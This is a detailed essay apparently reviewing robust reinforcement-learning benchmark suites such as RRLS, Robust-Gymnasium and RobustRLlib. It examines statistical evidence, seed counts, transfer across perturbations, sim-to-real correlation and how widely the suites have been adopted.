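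In RRLS, noise from one task, HumanoidStandup, obscures the results on the others. M2TD3 leads domain randomization by 0.48 in average worst-case score. Treating the tasks as independent and the units as exact, I get a standard error of about 0.34 for that lead, so it is weak evidence. Without HumanoidStandup, the lead falls to 0.36 but its standard error falls to about 0.11, which makes the evidence fairly strong. Dropping a task after seeing the results is normally a bad idea, but this task's unit of score can't be distinguished from zero, which is a reason to drop it whichever method scores higher. Even so, most of the remaining lead comes from Ant and Walker.

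Ranking the algorithms on each task and combining the ranks avoids the problem of units. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) did this for agents playing 57 Atari games, and the rankings on 15 of the games differed considerably from the best overall ranking, so the choice of games still matters. Ranks also discard the size of each gap. M2TD3 beats domain randomization on four of the five RRLS tasks, but its win on HumanoidStandup, which may be chance, counts as much as its win on Ant.

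### How many training runs?

Zouitine and colleagues trained each method with ten random seeds. Chen and colleagues used five for most experiments and three for the humanoid and drawer experiments. Each seed produces a different controller, so testing one controller for more episodes doesn't show how a controller from another training run would perform.

*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, measured the effect of the number of training seeds by training every baseline 20 times on eight tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the final score was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five, and adding more seeds narrowed it only slightly further. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. A small published spread from three seeds is therefore weak evidence that a result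 is reliable.

Smaller gaps in performance take more seeds to detect. In *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents that explore grid worlds, detecting a difference of 20 percentage points in success rate took 3 seeds, 10 points took 11, and 5 points took 43. Halving the gap takes about four times as many runs. These figures don't transfer directly to RobustRLlib, whose main comparisons average over several tasks and methods, but they are a reason to be cautious about small gaps between two algorithms on one task.

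The same study tested its agents on 64 maps and found that, for one agent, this was too few to estimate success on maps in general to within 5 points, no matter how many seeds were used. Likewise, ten more runs on Hopper would improve our estimate for Hopper but give us no information about robots outside the suite.

Reporting only which algorithm has the higher mean is misleading, because even two identical algorithms almost never get the same mean score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes Agarwal and colleagues' analysis of results on Atari games, with five runs per game. When they compared only point estimates, a useless change looked beneficial in about half of all comparisons. Several well-known improvements disappeared or reversed once the analysis accounted for uncertainty.

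Agarwal and colleagues recommend the *interquartile mean*, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), the original comparison used three seeds, and a repeat added six more. With all nine runs, the interquartile mean drops the two best and two worst and averages the middle five. With only the original three, a quarter rounds down to zero runs, so the interquartile mean is the same as the ordinary mean.

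The interquartile mean is good for comparing typical performance, but I would not use it alone in a test of robustness. If five runs score 900, 890, 880, 870 and 50, the interquartile mean is 880 and the ordinary mean is 718. The controller that scored 50 fell over, which is the kind of failure a robustness test is meant to detect. With so few runs, it is easy to report all five scores.

Extra compute is sometimes better used for tuning than for more seeds. In *CRAX*, lowering one PPO setting, the limit on how far each update can move the policy, from 0.3 to 0.1 raised three methods' rewards on one task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, putting them ahead of a method that had previously scored higher. Running twenty seeds at 0.3 would have measured the rewards more precisely but still ranked the methods wrongly. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026)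 also found that the apparent best algorithm depends on the tuning budget, as well as on the metric and the data.

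## Do suite results carry over to other perturbations and real machines?

Nearly all of RobustRLlib's 220 library-wide configurations change the physics, so a high score there is direct evidence only about changes in physics. An engineer worried about a faulty sensor, or running a real robot, has to assume that the result carries over. Chen and colleagues examined part of this question by testing 14 robust and two standard methods on one source of perturbation at a time.

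### From one perturbation to another

These single-source tests cover 44 configurations, which are 22 settings on Hopper, each used once for online methods and once for offline ones. Frozen policies face five settings for each of four sources:

| Source | Examples of the settings |
|---|---|
| Observations | Random noise, or the small false reading that most changes the policy's command |
| Actions | Random noise, a constant offset on every motor, or a push against the chosen command |
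| Dynamics | Weak, fading or fluctuating motors, or a 60-newton shove to the torso every 250 steps |
| Latency | Observations 2 to 16 milliseconds late, or commands up to 8 milliseconds late |

Among the online methods, SAC with domain randomization (DR-SAC) did best under perturbations to dynamics and latency, and ATLA-SA-PPO, which trains against false observations, did best under perturbations to observations and actions. The best offline method depended on the source of the perturbation. Chen and colleagues conclude that the perturbation a method targets does not fully predict which perturbations it will handle best.

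The online results are less surprising than they may seem. Both leading methods won on the source of perturbation they target, DR-SAC on dynamics and ATLA-SA-PPO on observations. Their other wins were on latency and actions, which none of the library's 17 robust methods targets, so any winner there had to be a method designed for something else. Targeting a source did not guarantee a win on it, since RARL also targets dynamics and plain ATLA also targets observations, but neither came first.

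The extra wins have plausible explanations, though nobody has tested them. ATLA-SA-PPO's training penalizes large changes in its commands when an observation changes slightly, so the policy is less likely to overreact to what it observes after a disturbed command pushes the body a little off course. For DR-SAC, a weak motor and a late command have a similar effect, since both leave the leg behind where it would otherwise be.

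The ranking also comes from a single simulated robot, and some of the tests may be easy for the winner, ATLA-SA-PPO. It was trained on Hopper with readings altered by up to 0.075, while the two adversarial observation tests use 0.02 and 0.05. If these numbers are on the same scale, the attacks in training were stronger than those in the two tests.

### Several perturbations at once

The compound tests on Hopper and Pusher use only the strongest online method, ATLA-SA-PPO, and the strongest offline method, RORL, whose commands and value estimates change little near the recorded states. Besides the altered physics described earlier, Hopper gets occasional shoves, noisy torques and commands that arrive one or two steps late. Pusher gets irregular control timing, noisy sensors and a goal moved by 25 centimetres.

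With all perturbations active, both methods fell below half their nominal score. Dynamics perturbations lowered scores the most on both tasks. Latency was next on Hopper, where it lowered the score by about two-thirds. Moving the goal on Pusher lowered the score by about a quarter.

Chen and colleagues treat the compound result as a sign that current algorithms cope poorly with several perturbations together. But on Hopper, latency alone cuts the score to a third, and dynamics perturbations alone cut it to less than that, so a combined score below half doesn't show that the perturbations reinforce each other. On Pusher, the dynamics ranges were so wide that they would probably have caused a large loss on their own. The compound test also didn't include DR-SAC, which performed best under the two perturbation sources that hurt Hopper most, so an existing algorithm may already do better.

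*THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Singh and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for robot arms, tested five policies on 20 tasks while varying 14 factors, such as lighting and the colour and mass of objects. Single changes typically reduced success by 30 to 50%, and all the changes together reduced it by at least 75%. With all the changes, the success rate of one policy, PerAct, fell from about 34% to 6%. When PerAct was also trained with all the changes present, it reached about 27%, so most of the loss came from not having trained on them and only a small part from the tasks being harder.

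### From one measure to another

A controller can also do well on one measure and badly on another in the same task. In RobustRLlib's drawer test on a simulated Franka arm, DR-PPO succeeded as often as SPiDR-PPO but never stayed within the joint strain limit.

SPiDR-PPO trains with that limit as a constraint, whereas DR-PPO only maximizes the task reward. DR-PPO might therefore break the limit just as often with an unaltered drawer, in which case its violations would reflect its training objective rather than a weakness under perturbation. They are still a good reason not to install DR-PPO on a real arm.

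Chen and colleagues found a similar outcome on the simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, where the two methods with the highest returns stayed upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of the episodes with delayed commands. The return score is based on five conditions, only one of which involves an unusual delay, so a method can score well and still fall often when commands are delayed. In the delay tests alone, SPiDR-PPO leads on both return and survival.

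### Measured on a robot, tested in a simulator

RobustRLlib's last test uses π0.5, a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it on demonstrations of the two-armed robot fitting a battery into a computer mouse, then varied eight factors in a simulator. At the largest settings, the policy kept 95% of its nominal performance when gravity changed but only 33% when the images were blurred. The amount of change in the image poorly predicted the loss in performance. The strongest blur altered the image by 13%, while a brightness change altered it about seven times as much but barely reduced performance.

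The score for this test measures how closely the arms follow the joint angles in a recorded demonstration. A policy would therefore lose points for fitting the battery by a different route, but hardly any for missing the slot by a millimetre if it followed the recording closely.

Level Q2 is realistic for two of the eight factors, command delay and command noise, because it matches measurements from the physical robot. Chen and colleagues did not run the policy on the robot under the same conditions, so it is unclear whether performance drops as much there as in the simulator. They also have no measurements of blur from the robot, so it is unclear whether its cameras ever produce images as bad as those that did the most harm.

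A direct check would be to run the policy on the robot and compare its score with the simulated one. The simulator would need to apply delay and noise together, since the real robot has both at once.

Even that check is difficult for Hopper and HalfCheetah, because they are not models of particular commercial robots and someone would have to build the machines first. The G1 and the Franka arm exist as real robots, but RobustRLlib tests them only in simulation.

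### Do simulated scores match hardware results?

Studies that compare simulated and real scores mostly use one of three measures. *Pearson's r* measures how close the points come to a straight line when each controller's simulated score is plotted against its real one. *Spearman's ρ* compares only the rankings. If *dᵢ* is the difference between controller *i*'s two ranks, and there are *n* controllers without ties, then

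$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Both measures run from −1 to 1, and 1 means perfect agreement. As *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) points out, it also matters how costly a wrong ranking is. Swapping two controllers that are almost equally good does little harm. The third measure, *mean maximum rank violation*, therefore finds each controller's worst misranking, in units of real performance, and averages these:

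$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_j \lvert R_i - R_j\rvert \cdot \mathbb{1}\left[(S_i < S_j) \ne (R_i < R_j)\right]$$

Here *S* is the simulated score, *R* is the real one, and the last factor is 1 if the simulator puts the pair in the wrong order and 0 otherwise.

The highest correlations come from robot arms. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports *r* = 0.96 and ρ = 0.98 between simulated scores for picking up objects and results from 752 real pick tasks, although these are general benchmark scores, not scores under perturbation. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports *r* = 0.91 for four policies on three tasks, under conditions that differed from training to varying degrees.

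These figures depend heavily on the simulator. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), a baseline built in Isaac Lab reached *r* = 0.24 for threading a rope and 0.65 for pushing a block. The study's own simulator reached 0.83 and 0.91 on the same tasks, even with one of its adjustments switched off. RobustRLlib's humanoid and drawer tests also run in Isaac Lab, but nobody has published equivalent figures for them.

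Two studies specifically compare the effects of perturbations. In *REALM*, Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025) ran three vision-language-action policies in simulation and on a real arm, with seven tasks, five perturbations and nearly 800 pairs of runs. They first adjusted the friction and inertia of the simulated joints until the arm moved like the real one. Simulated and real scores were strongly correlated overall and under each perturbation, with *p* < 0.001 in every case. The *p*-value alone is weak evidence of a strong correlation, since with 800 independent pairs even a correlation of 0.12 would give *p* < 0.001. The better evidence is that most points lie close to the line where the simulated and real scores are equal.

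Pumacay and colleagues found *R*² = 0.614 between simulated and real results on four tasks, a correlation of about 0.78. But they trained one model on real demonstrations and another in simulation, so they compared two different controllers' responses to similar changes. The agreement also depended on what was changed, with *R*² about 0.5 for the colour of the handled object and the position of the camera, and between 0.74 and 0.94 for seven other factors, including the colour of the table. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends checking each kind of perturbation separately.

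All this is encouraging for tests of camera-guided arms. It is weaker evidence for the main suites, which mostly test walkers under altered physics.

### Legged robots and pendulums

The results for controllers trained by reinforcement learning are less reassuring. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (Khor and Weng, 2025) tested 13 versions of a G1 walking controller, all saved after the reward had levelled off. Each version stepped in place in MuJoCo and in the laboratory. The simulation and laboratory rankings hardly agreed, with ρ below 0.25, and adding a trained adversary to the simulation did not improve the agreement. Random rankings of 13 controllers give ρ a standard deviation of about 0.29, so the agreement is no better than chance.

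This was a hard test because all 13 controllers were fairly good. A simulator might easily distinguish them from a controller that falls over immediately and still fail to rank them correctly. But people do use the top of a benchmark table to choose between good controllers.

In a second experiment, five versions of the controller walked over foam pads, baseballs and frisbees. The simulation replaced these objects with pushes of up to 20 newtons on the robot's ankles and feet. When Khor and Weng scored the controllers on nearly the full training reward, the simulated and real rankings matched exactly, which had a 1 in 120 probability of happening by chance. When they scored only how upright and steady the torso was, the rank correlation ρ was −0.3. How well the simulation predicted the real ranking therefore depended on the score they used.

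Khor and Weng propose a more cautious simulated score. If *q*(*s*) is how often the controller visited state *s* in simulation, they look for other frequencies *w*(*s*) that make the average reward as low as possible:

$$\min_w \sum_s r(s)\,w(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(w \,\|\, q) \le k$$

The constraint limits how far *w* may depart from *q*. It applies the idea of the robust objective to the states a controller visits instead of to the physics. The constraint raised ρ to as much as 0.55 for the 13 controllers, and from −0.3 to 0.9 for the five. However, the best value of *k* was known only after the hardware results were available.

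They also offer a proof that the cautious score never ranks controllers less reliably than the ordinary one, but I don't think it works. It requires that the new frequencies reduce the variance of the reward, and they can increase it. For example, if a controller gets a reward of 1 in 90% of states and 0 in the rest, the variance is 0.09. Raising the weight of the zero-reward states to 30% increases the variance to 0.21.

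The competition described in *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Athletic Intelligence* (Wiebe, Turcato et al., 2025) comes closest to pairing a perturbation suite with a matching machine. Four learned controllers had to swing up a double pendulum and balance it, using a motor at the elbow (the acrobot) or at the shoulder (the pendubot). In simulation, the robustness score was the average success rate under six kinds of perturbation, including wrong model parameters, noise and delay. On the real pendulum, each controller had ten attempts, with random torques applied at unpredictable times.

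| Controller | Acrobot, simulated robustness | Acrobot, real successes | Acrobot, real score | Pendubot, simulated robustness | Pendubot, real successes | Pendubot, real score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HistorySAC | 0.75 | 1 of 10 | 0.03 | 0.77 | 7 of 10 | 0.34 |
| AR-EAPO | 0.73 | 8 of 10 | 0.34 | 0.91 | 10 of 10 | 0.65 |
| EvolSAC | 0.69 | 0 of 10 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 2 of 10 | 0.07 |
| MC-PILCO | 0.24 | 10 of 10 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 10 of 10 | 0.64 |

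From these figures, I get ρ = −0.4 for the acrobot and 0.2 for the pendubot, but four controllers are too few for either number to mean much. The rank violation for the acrobot is 0.34, almost as large as the best real score, so choosing a controller by its simulated robustness could have been a serious mistake.

Part of the mismatch comes from how teams prepared their controllers for the hardware. MC-PILCO's team trained the winning controller on data from the real acrobot, so it was not the one that had scored 0.24. EvolSAC's team could not attend and did not tune its controller for the hardware on site. Even so, HistorySAC succeeded in about three-quarters of the simulated tests but in only one of ten real attempts. In the competition's fourth edition, teams develop their controllers directly on the physical pendulum, according to *Real-Time Nonlinear MPC via Sequential Quadratic Programming*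 (2026).

Simulated tests can also rank controllers correctly but badly understate the gap between them. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared a new training method with domain randomization on the humanoid TOCABI. Under unfamiliar simulated conditions, success fell by 1.3% for the new method and 4.6% for domain randomization. On a real gym mat 6 centimetres thick, the robot fell with the domain-randomized controllers from every training seed but kept walking with all the controllers trained by the new method.

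None of these studies uses the Real-World RL suite, RRLS, Robust-Gymnasium or RobustRLlib. No published study appears to correlate scores on any of the four with hardware results for the same controllers. RobustRLlib's G1 test would be a good starting point for one, because an engineer can delay the commands in software, strap weights to the robot and lay down a slippery floor. Its five methods and three seeds give 15 controllers, so the correlation ρ would have to exceed about 0.5 to be clearly distinguishable from chance.

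### Imitated difficulties and real problems

In *Gym4ReaL*, Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues (2025) object more broadly that the Real-World RL suite, RRLS and safe-control-gym use virtual tasks to simulate some of the difficulties of real-world problems instead of addressing those problems directly. Their suite has six practical tasks: releasing water from a dam, running a lift, managing a battery on a small power grid, picking up small parts with a robot arm, trading currencies and supplying a town with water.

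These tasks are simulations too, and the robot arm runs in MuJoCo. The main difference is that the power-grid task gets its difficulty from real-world datasets, whereas the designer of a perturbation suite chooses how much noise to add. The results are also easier to interpret, because a failure such as an overflowing dam corresponds to a real problem, unlike a fallen Hopper.

The best defence of suites is that they let researchers control each factor and so identify causes. Over a year at the dam, inflow, demand and the season all change together, so researchers cannot tell from an overflow which of them the controller failed to handle. On Hopper, they can double the delay and keep everything else the same, including the random draws. Sedlacek and colleagues similarly argue against relying on shared real-robot tests, because these do not vary one factor at a time and their set-ups often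 change. Chen and colleagues use their single-source tests to diagnose what each method is good at.

That control lets researchers identify causes only within the simulator, and the hardware results above are a reason not to assume that the same causes matter equally on a real machine. But the two approaches can be combined. Gym4ReaL lets users change the dynamics of its tasks, so a researcher could replay the same year at the dam and alter only the inflow. Salaorni and colleagues found that PPO beat four simple rules over 13 one-year episodes, and lowering the inflow would show whether it still beats them in a drought.

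## Have researchers adopted the suites?

A perturbation suite makes results comparable only if different groups run the same test. It is hard to tell whether they do, because researchers can draw on a suite in several ways. They may cite it, run its code, keep its default perturbation ranges, or report its standard score, such as the mean return at the Real-World RL suite's Medium level. Only a standard score lets other groups compare their own results directly.

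Citation totals are poor evidence of use. For example, *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, by Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues, cites the journal paper on the Real-World RL suite in its first sentence, but only for the general point that deep reinforcement learning is promising for real-world decisions. The experiments then run the suite's tasks and safety constraints over test ranges that Queeney and colleagues chose themselves, and they report no score on the combined benchmark. A citation count would not distinguish this paper from one that cited the suite in its first sentence and never ran it.

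### The Real-World RL suite after 2020

Google Research created the suite's public repository on 23 March 2020 and last changed the code on 11 August 2020. People have kept finding it since, and by the end of March 2025 it had 352 stars (bookmarks on the code-hosting site GitHub) and 29 forks (personal copies that users can edit). SourcePulse's *realworldrl_suite*, an undated page on a site that tracks open-source projects, lists 364 stars. A star shows only that someone noticed the project. Forks are better evidence of use, but anyone can install the suite without forking it, and some people fork projects they never run.

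Published experiments are better evidence. In 2020 the suite's developers released their offline recordings through RL Unplugged, a larger collection of such datasets. The recordings of disturbed tasks use the default Easy level. Four of the collection's authors (Dulac-Arnold, Li, Mankowitz and Paduraru) are among the seven who wrote the suite's paper, so RL Unplugged is not a sign of outside interest. Mankowitz also led a 2020 study of robust control under safety limits that used the suite's tasks.

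Zahavy and colleagues then reported standard scores for the new agents STAC and STACX in 2020, and Hubert and colleagues did so for another new agent, Sampled MuZero, in 2021. Both groups kept the default Easy, Medium and Hard settings, so their scores can be compared directly with those of D4PG and DMPO. Both also worked at DeepMind, which had helped to build the suite. No one seems to have reported standard scores since.

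Outside DeepMind and Google, Queeney and Benosman used the suite in 2023 to test RAMU, a method for safe control when the physics is uncertain. Queeney and colleagues reused that experimental design. They kept the suite's code and safety constraints but not its physical changes:

| Body | Varied in the suite's own experiments | Varied by Queeney and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Pole length, from 0.9–1.1 m (mildest) to 0.3–3.0 m (widest) | Pole length, 0.75–1.25 m |
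| Walker | Thigh length, from 0.225–0.25 m to 0.1–0.7 m | Torso length, 0.1–0.5 m |
| Quadruped | Shin length, up to 2.0 m | Torso density, half to one and a half times normal |

They also trained each controller for 1 million steps instead of about 30 million and froze it before testing, so their results can't be compared with the scores of D4PG or Sampled MuZero. They can be compared with RAMU's, because one researcher used the same test design in both papers. Policies trained with the newer method stayed within the safety limit in 87% of cases, compared with 80% for RAMU and 51% for the ordinary safe-learning method that both build on.

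### Who uses RRLS?

There is less evidence that researchers have adopted RRLS. According to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, its repository had 20 stars and no forks on 24 December 2024, six months after the paper came out. The last recorded change was made the same day. Comparing these figures with the Real-World RL suite's 352 stars would be unfair, because that suite had five years to collect them and carries Google's name.

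Two searches of the preprint server arXiv found only two papers that use RRLS, both from 2024: *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (the study of slow adversaries) and the paper that introduced IWOCS. Everyone who wrote them also co-wrote the RRLS paper. Such searches can easily miss a paper that names the suite only in its experiments section, so researchers outside this group may also have used it.

Even the IWOCS paper doesn't clearly show that the package itself was useful. Zouitine and colleagues credit the paper's parameter ranges and training budgets to Tanabe and colleagues, who wrote the M2TD3 paper. A group can copy the ranges from that paper without installing RRLS, and a count of RRLS uses would miss that group.

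*Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, by Zouitine and colleagues, uses the same tasks and scale as RRLS. Its scores for M2TD3 match those in the RRLS paper to the second decimal place, including the spread between seeds, so the two papers almost certainly share the same training runs. Readers can therefore compare results across the two papers without running new experiments. A version of M2TD3 with a slow adversary scored 1.02 in the worst case and 2.91 on average, while domain randomization scored 0.52 and 1.68 in the RRLS paper. The new method therefore beats domain randomization even on average return. So far, the group that created RRLS is the only one known to have benefited from the common scale.

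### Borrowing parts of Robust-Gymnasium

Researchers have taken several things from Robust-Gymnasium, but rarely a complete test. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) comes closest. It compares a new method with other robust ones on the suite's HalfCheetah task and appears to come from an outside group. However, the researchers added their own limit on energy use to the task. Robust-Gymnasium includes tasks with safety limits, but these would have needed further adaptation to suit the method. The energy limit decides the result, since the method with the highest return breaks it. Another group would need both the task and the limit to compare its own method.

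*Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026), a study of agents that decide when planning is worth the time, borrows only Robust-Gymnasium's division of disturbances into observation, action and environment. It sorts five kinds of disturbance into these categories and applies them, with its own ranges, to 102 tasks from other sources. One disturbance is a kick to the body once or twice per episode, at a random moment between 10% and 90% of the way through.

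Researchers can also reuse the published results without running new experiments. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) re-analyses the scores of PPO on HalfCheetah under noise. Disturbed observations lower PPO's score more than disturbed commands at both noise levels, but the loss from command noise grows more between the lower level and the higher one. The re-analysis also separates out the results for noisy rewards, which compare policies trained under different conditions and so can't show how much a single trained policy degrades.

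Two further papers share authors with Robust-Gymnasium. Shangding Gu and Laixi Shi also worked on RobustRLlib, in which Chen and colleagues keep and extend the earlier suite's way of adding random disturbances. Gu, Muning Wen and Costas Spanos also worked on OmniPiano. Its robustness part has 216 task settings, and Xu and colleagues sort the disturbances much as Robust-Gymnasium does, but the piano, the sizes of the disturbances and the scores are new.

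That makes five papers that build on Robust-Gymnasium in some way. At least two share authors with it, and only the paper with the energy limit clearly runs one of its tasks. So far, researchers have used the suite more as a way to describe disturbances than as a common test. RobustRLlib came out on 26 October 2026, so it is too early to judge whether anyone outside its team will use it.

### Predecessors missing from the reference lists

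Suites have also made little use of one another. In June 2024, Zouitine and colleagues presented RRLS as a response to the lack of standardized benchmarks for robust reinforcement learning. Their paper cites about fifteen other benchmarks, including Atari games and levels from Sonic the Hedgehog, but it does not cite the Real-World RL suite. It does cite RL Unplugged, the collection that distributes that suite's recordings.

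The reference list of *Robust Gymnasium* also omits the Real-World RL suite. In an appendix, Gu and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, RRLS is the only existing benchmark designed specifically for evaluating robustness. The 2018 paper by Packer and colleagues, who had built a common test with six tasks for much the same reason, is missing from both lists and from RobustRLlib's.

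RRLS is partly justified in introducing a new benchmark, because it was designed to measure worst-case performance, while the Real-World RL suite mostly reports the mean return of agents that learn while disturbed. That reason doesn't apply to Robust-Gymnasium, which disturbs observations and commands with random noise, often during training, as the Real-World RL suite had allowed since 2020.

RobustRLlib does cite all three. Chen and colleagues also compare it with *RoAd-RL* (2026), a library for attacking a policy's observations and testing defences that process each observation before the policy receives it. Their comparison counts how many of four parts of the task (observations, actions, transitions and rewards or costs) each benchmark had disturbed in its published experiments, and whether those experiments included delays or several sources of disturbance at once:

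| Benchmark | Parts disturbed, out of four | Delays | Several sources at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-World RL suite (2020) | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| RRLS (2024) | 2 | No | Partly |
| Robust-Gymnasium (2025) | 4 | No | Yes |
| RoAd-RL (2026) | 1 | No | No |
| RobustRLlib (2026) | 4 | Yes | Yes |

The column for delays shows that a test can be dropped and later listed as new when designers overlook earlier work. The Real-World RL suite tested delays in 2020. Gu and colleagues mention time delays as one reason an agent's observations may be wrong, but by this count their suite's experiments don't test any. RobustRLlib included delays again in 2026. Chen and colleagues list them among its additions to earlier robust benchmarks, although their own table shows that the Real-World RL suite already had them. They place that suite in a separate group of benchmarks for "related settings".

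Between June 2024 and November 2026, researchers released seven benchmarks that test at least some learned controllers under disturbed or realistic conditions: RRLS, Robust-Gymnasium, Gym4ReaL, RoAd-RL, MSK-Bench, RobustRLlib and OmniPiano. Each covers something the others lack. Salaorni and colleagues, for instance, built Gym4ReaL because they thought existing benchmarks too often let the agent see everything and kept conditions fixed. But each benchmark also has its own tasks and scale, so testing a method on one doesn't give it a score on the other six.

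### What method papers test on

The suites should have most affected papers that introduce a new robust method, but in a small sample, none of the four papers that proposed and tested a method appears to use a suite. The sample comes from one arXiv search in early December 2026 for experiments with distributionally robust reinforcement learning on MuJoCo tasks. Distributionally robust methods prepare for the worst probability distribution in some set. The search covered papers from March 2025 onwards and returned eight results, including these four. It included the name of Robust-Gymnasium, which should have favoured papers that use it.

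*DR-SAC* (2025) introduces a distributionally robust version of SAC, unrelated to the domain randomization method with the same abbreviation in RobustRLlib. Its tasks include CartPole, LunarLander and a reaching arm. The researchers chose the disturbances themselves, including weaker engines, wind, stiffer joints, random actions and noise on some sensor readings. The new method performed best overall on CartPole and at most wind levels on LunarLander. RFQI, an earlier robust method, did worse on LunarLander than the plain algorithm it builds on.

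*Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Hopper, Humanoid, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. It adds Gaussian noise to the observations, sometimes replaces the policy's action with a random one, and changes the environment. Its score is the average return under disturbances absent from training. Robust-Gymnasium includes the same four simulated robots and the same kind of observation noise, so it could have supplied at least part of this test.

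*Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) is mainly theoretical, and none of the main suites would have been much help. It tests its algorithm on Frozen Lake, a small grid game, and on an invented problem with five states and three time steps. Both environments are small enough to draw in full on a page and see why a policy fails.

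*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is the most telling of the four. It tests a way to make a trained agent more cautious, without retraining, on Hopper and a reaching arm. On Hopper, the researchers vary torso mass and floor friction, following Pinto and colleagues (2017), and they explain that copying an earlier choice avoids "the possibility of cherry-picking". A suite with fixed ranges should solve that problem. RRLS has a Hopper task that varies the same two quantities, but the researchers take their neutral test from the 2017 paper, which is about a method. On the reaching arm, they vary joint damping and gear ratio.

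Four papers are too few to estimate how common the suites are. If one in five such papers used a suite, a random sample of four would still include none that did 41% of the time. If half used one, that chance would be 6%, so the sample is reasonable evidence only against very wide adoption.

### Old software and long training runs

One obvious explanation for the Real-World RL suite's neglect is its outdated software. Google Research's instructions for its PPO example require TensorFlow 1.15, which doesn't run on Python versions later than 3.7. They also fetch a second package through a type of web address that GitHub stopped supporting in 2022, so the command fails as written. The examples also look for a MuJoCo licence key, although MuJoCo has been free since 2021.

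This must put some people off, but it can't be the whole explanation. The PPO example requires TensorFlow 1.15, but the disturbed tasks don't, and Queeney and Benosman got the tasks working in 2023, three years after the last change to the code. Age also doesn't explain why researchers have been slow to adopt the newer suites. RRLS had a smaller obstacle at first, because SuReLI asked users to build Gymnasium from source until its version 1.0 came out in October 2024.

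Computing cost is a more plausible obstacle for the Real-World RL suite than for RRLS. Although Dulac-Arnold and colleagues wanted researchers to be able to test their algorithms quickly, a full set of scores on the combined benchmark covers four tasks at three levels. With five seeds and 30 million steps per run, one algorithm needs 1.8 billion training steps. The tests that Queeney and colleagues designed need 25 runs of 1 million steps, for a total of 25 million, or 1/72 as many. They give no sign that they chose shorter runs to save money, so it is conjecture that cost kept them from using the standard scores.

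Evaluating a new method on RRLS takes 50 training runs of 5 million steps each, or 250 million steps in total, plus up to 250 million more for testing. Zouitine and colleagues did this for five methods on one desktop computer with a single graphics card. A standard test can also save computing time, because a group that trusts the published scores doesn't have to train every rival method itself, as it would if it used its own test.

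### Freedom to choose, and tasks that don't fit

A less flattering explanation is that researchers like to choose their own perturbations because a favourable choice makes their method look better. When Queeney and colleagues trained domain randomization on variations of the quantity that they later tested, its policies met the safety limit in 76% of cases. When they trained it on a different quantity, such as the mass of the pole instead of its length, the policies met the limit in only 55% of cases, compared with 51% for a method with no robustness training. They published both figures for domain randomization, but reporting only the lower one would have made their own method look much stronger by comparison.

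The remark about cherry-picking in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* shows that at least some researchers worry about this, but I know of no direct evidence that anyone avoids the suites for that reason. A suite doesn't fully remove the problem. With Robust-Gymnasium, for example, the user still chooses the task, the disturbance and its size. The people who build a suite may also have methods of their own to promote. Laixi Shi co-wrote the paper on SPiDR, which came out ahead in RobustRLlib's humanoid and drawer tests. That is no reason to think those tests are biased, but an independent group's results would be more convincing.

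The explanation with the best direct support is that the suite often lacks the test a researcher needs. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization* gives this as its reason for writing an energy limit. A similar mismatch may explain why *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* borrows only Robust-Gymnasium's categories. The paper's 102 tasks come from DMControl, MetaWorld, MyoSuite and ManiSkill2, none of which is among Robust-Gymnasium's eleven families. Researchers comparing a new planner with earlier ones will naturally keep the tasks on which the earlier ones have scores, and add disturbances to those.

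Chen and colleagues try to make this easier in RobustRLlib. Their description of a perturbation doesn't depend on the simulator, so in principle each new simulator needs only one adapter, a piece of code that translates the description into the simulator's own commands. Adapters can be hard to write, though. ManiSkill2 runs on a different physics engine from MuJoCo, and *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* had to leave out one ManiSkill2 task because changing the physics of certain objects crashed the program.

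### Do roboticists prefer real robots?

People who have a robot can disturb it directly. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) does this in four tasks, including closing a bin and picking up a spoon, by disturbing the objects according to set rules. The success rates of three existing methods were:

| Method | Close bin, normal | Close bin, disturbed | Pick up spoon, normal | Pick up spoon, disturbed |
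|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| HIL-SERL | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| ConRFT | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.60 |

These losses are large and matter in practice, and no simulated Hopper could have revealed them. All three methods closed the bin almost every time under normal conditions, but their success rates differed clearly when the bin was disturbed. However, the test is small and hard to repeat. Every rate in the table is a multiple of one-fifteenth, so each probably comes from 15 attempts, whereas a full RRLS test of one controller uses 5,000 episodes. Another laboratory would need the same bin, the same arm and a person who disturbs the bin in the same way.

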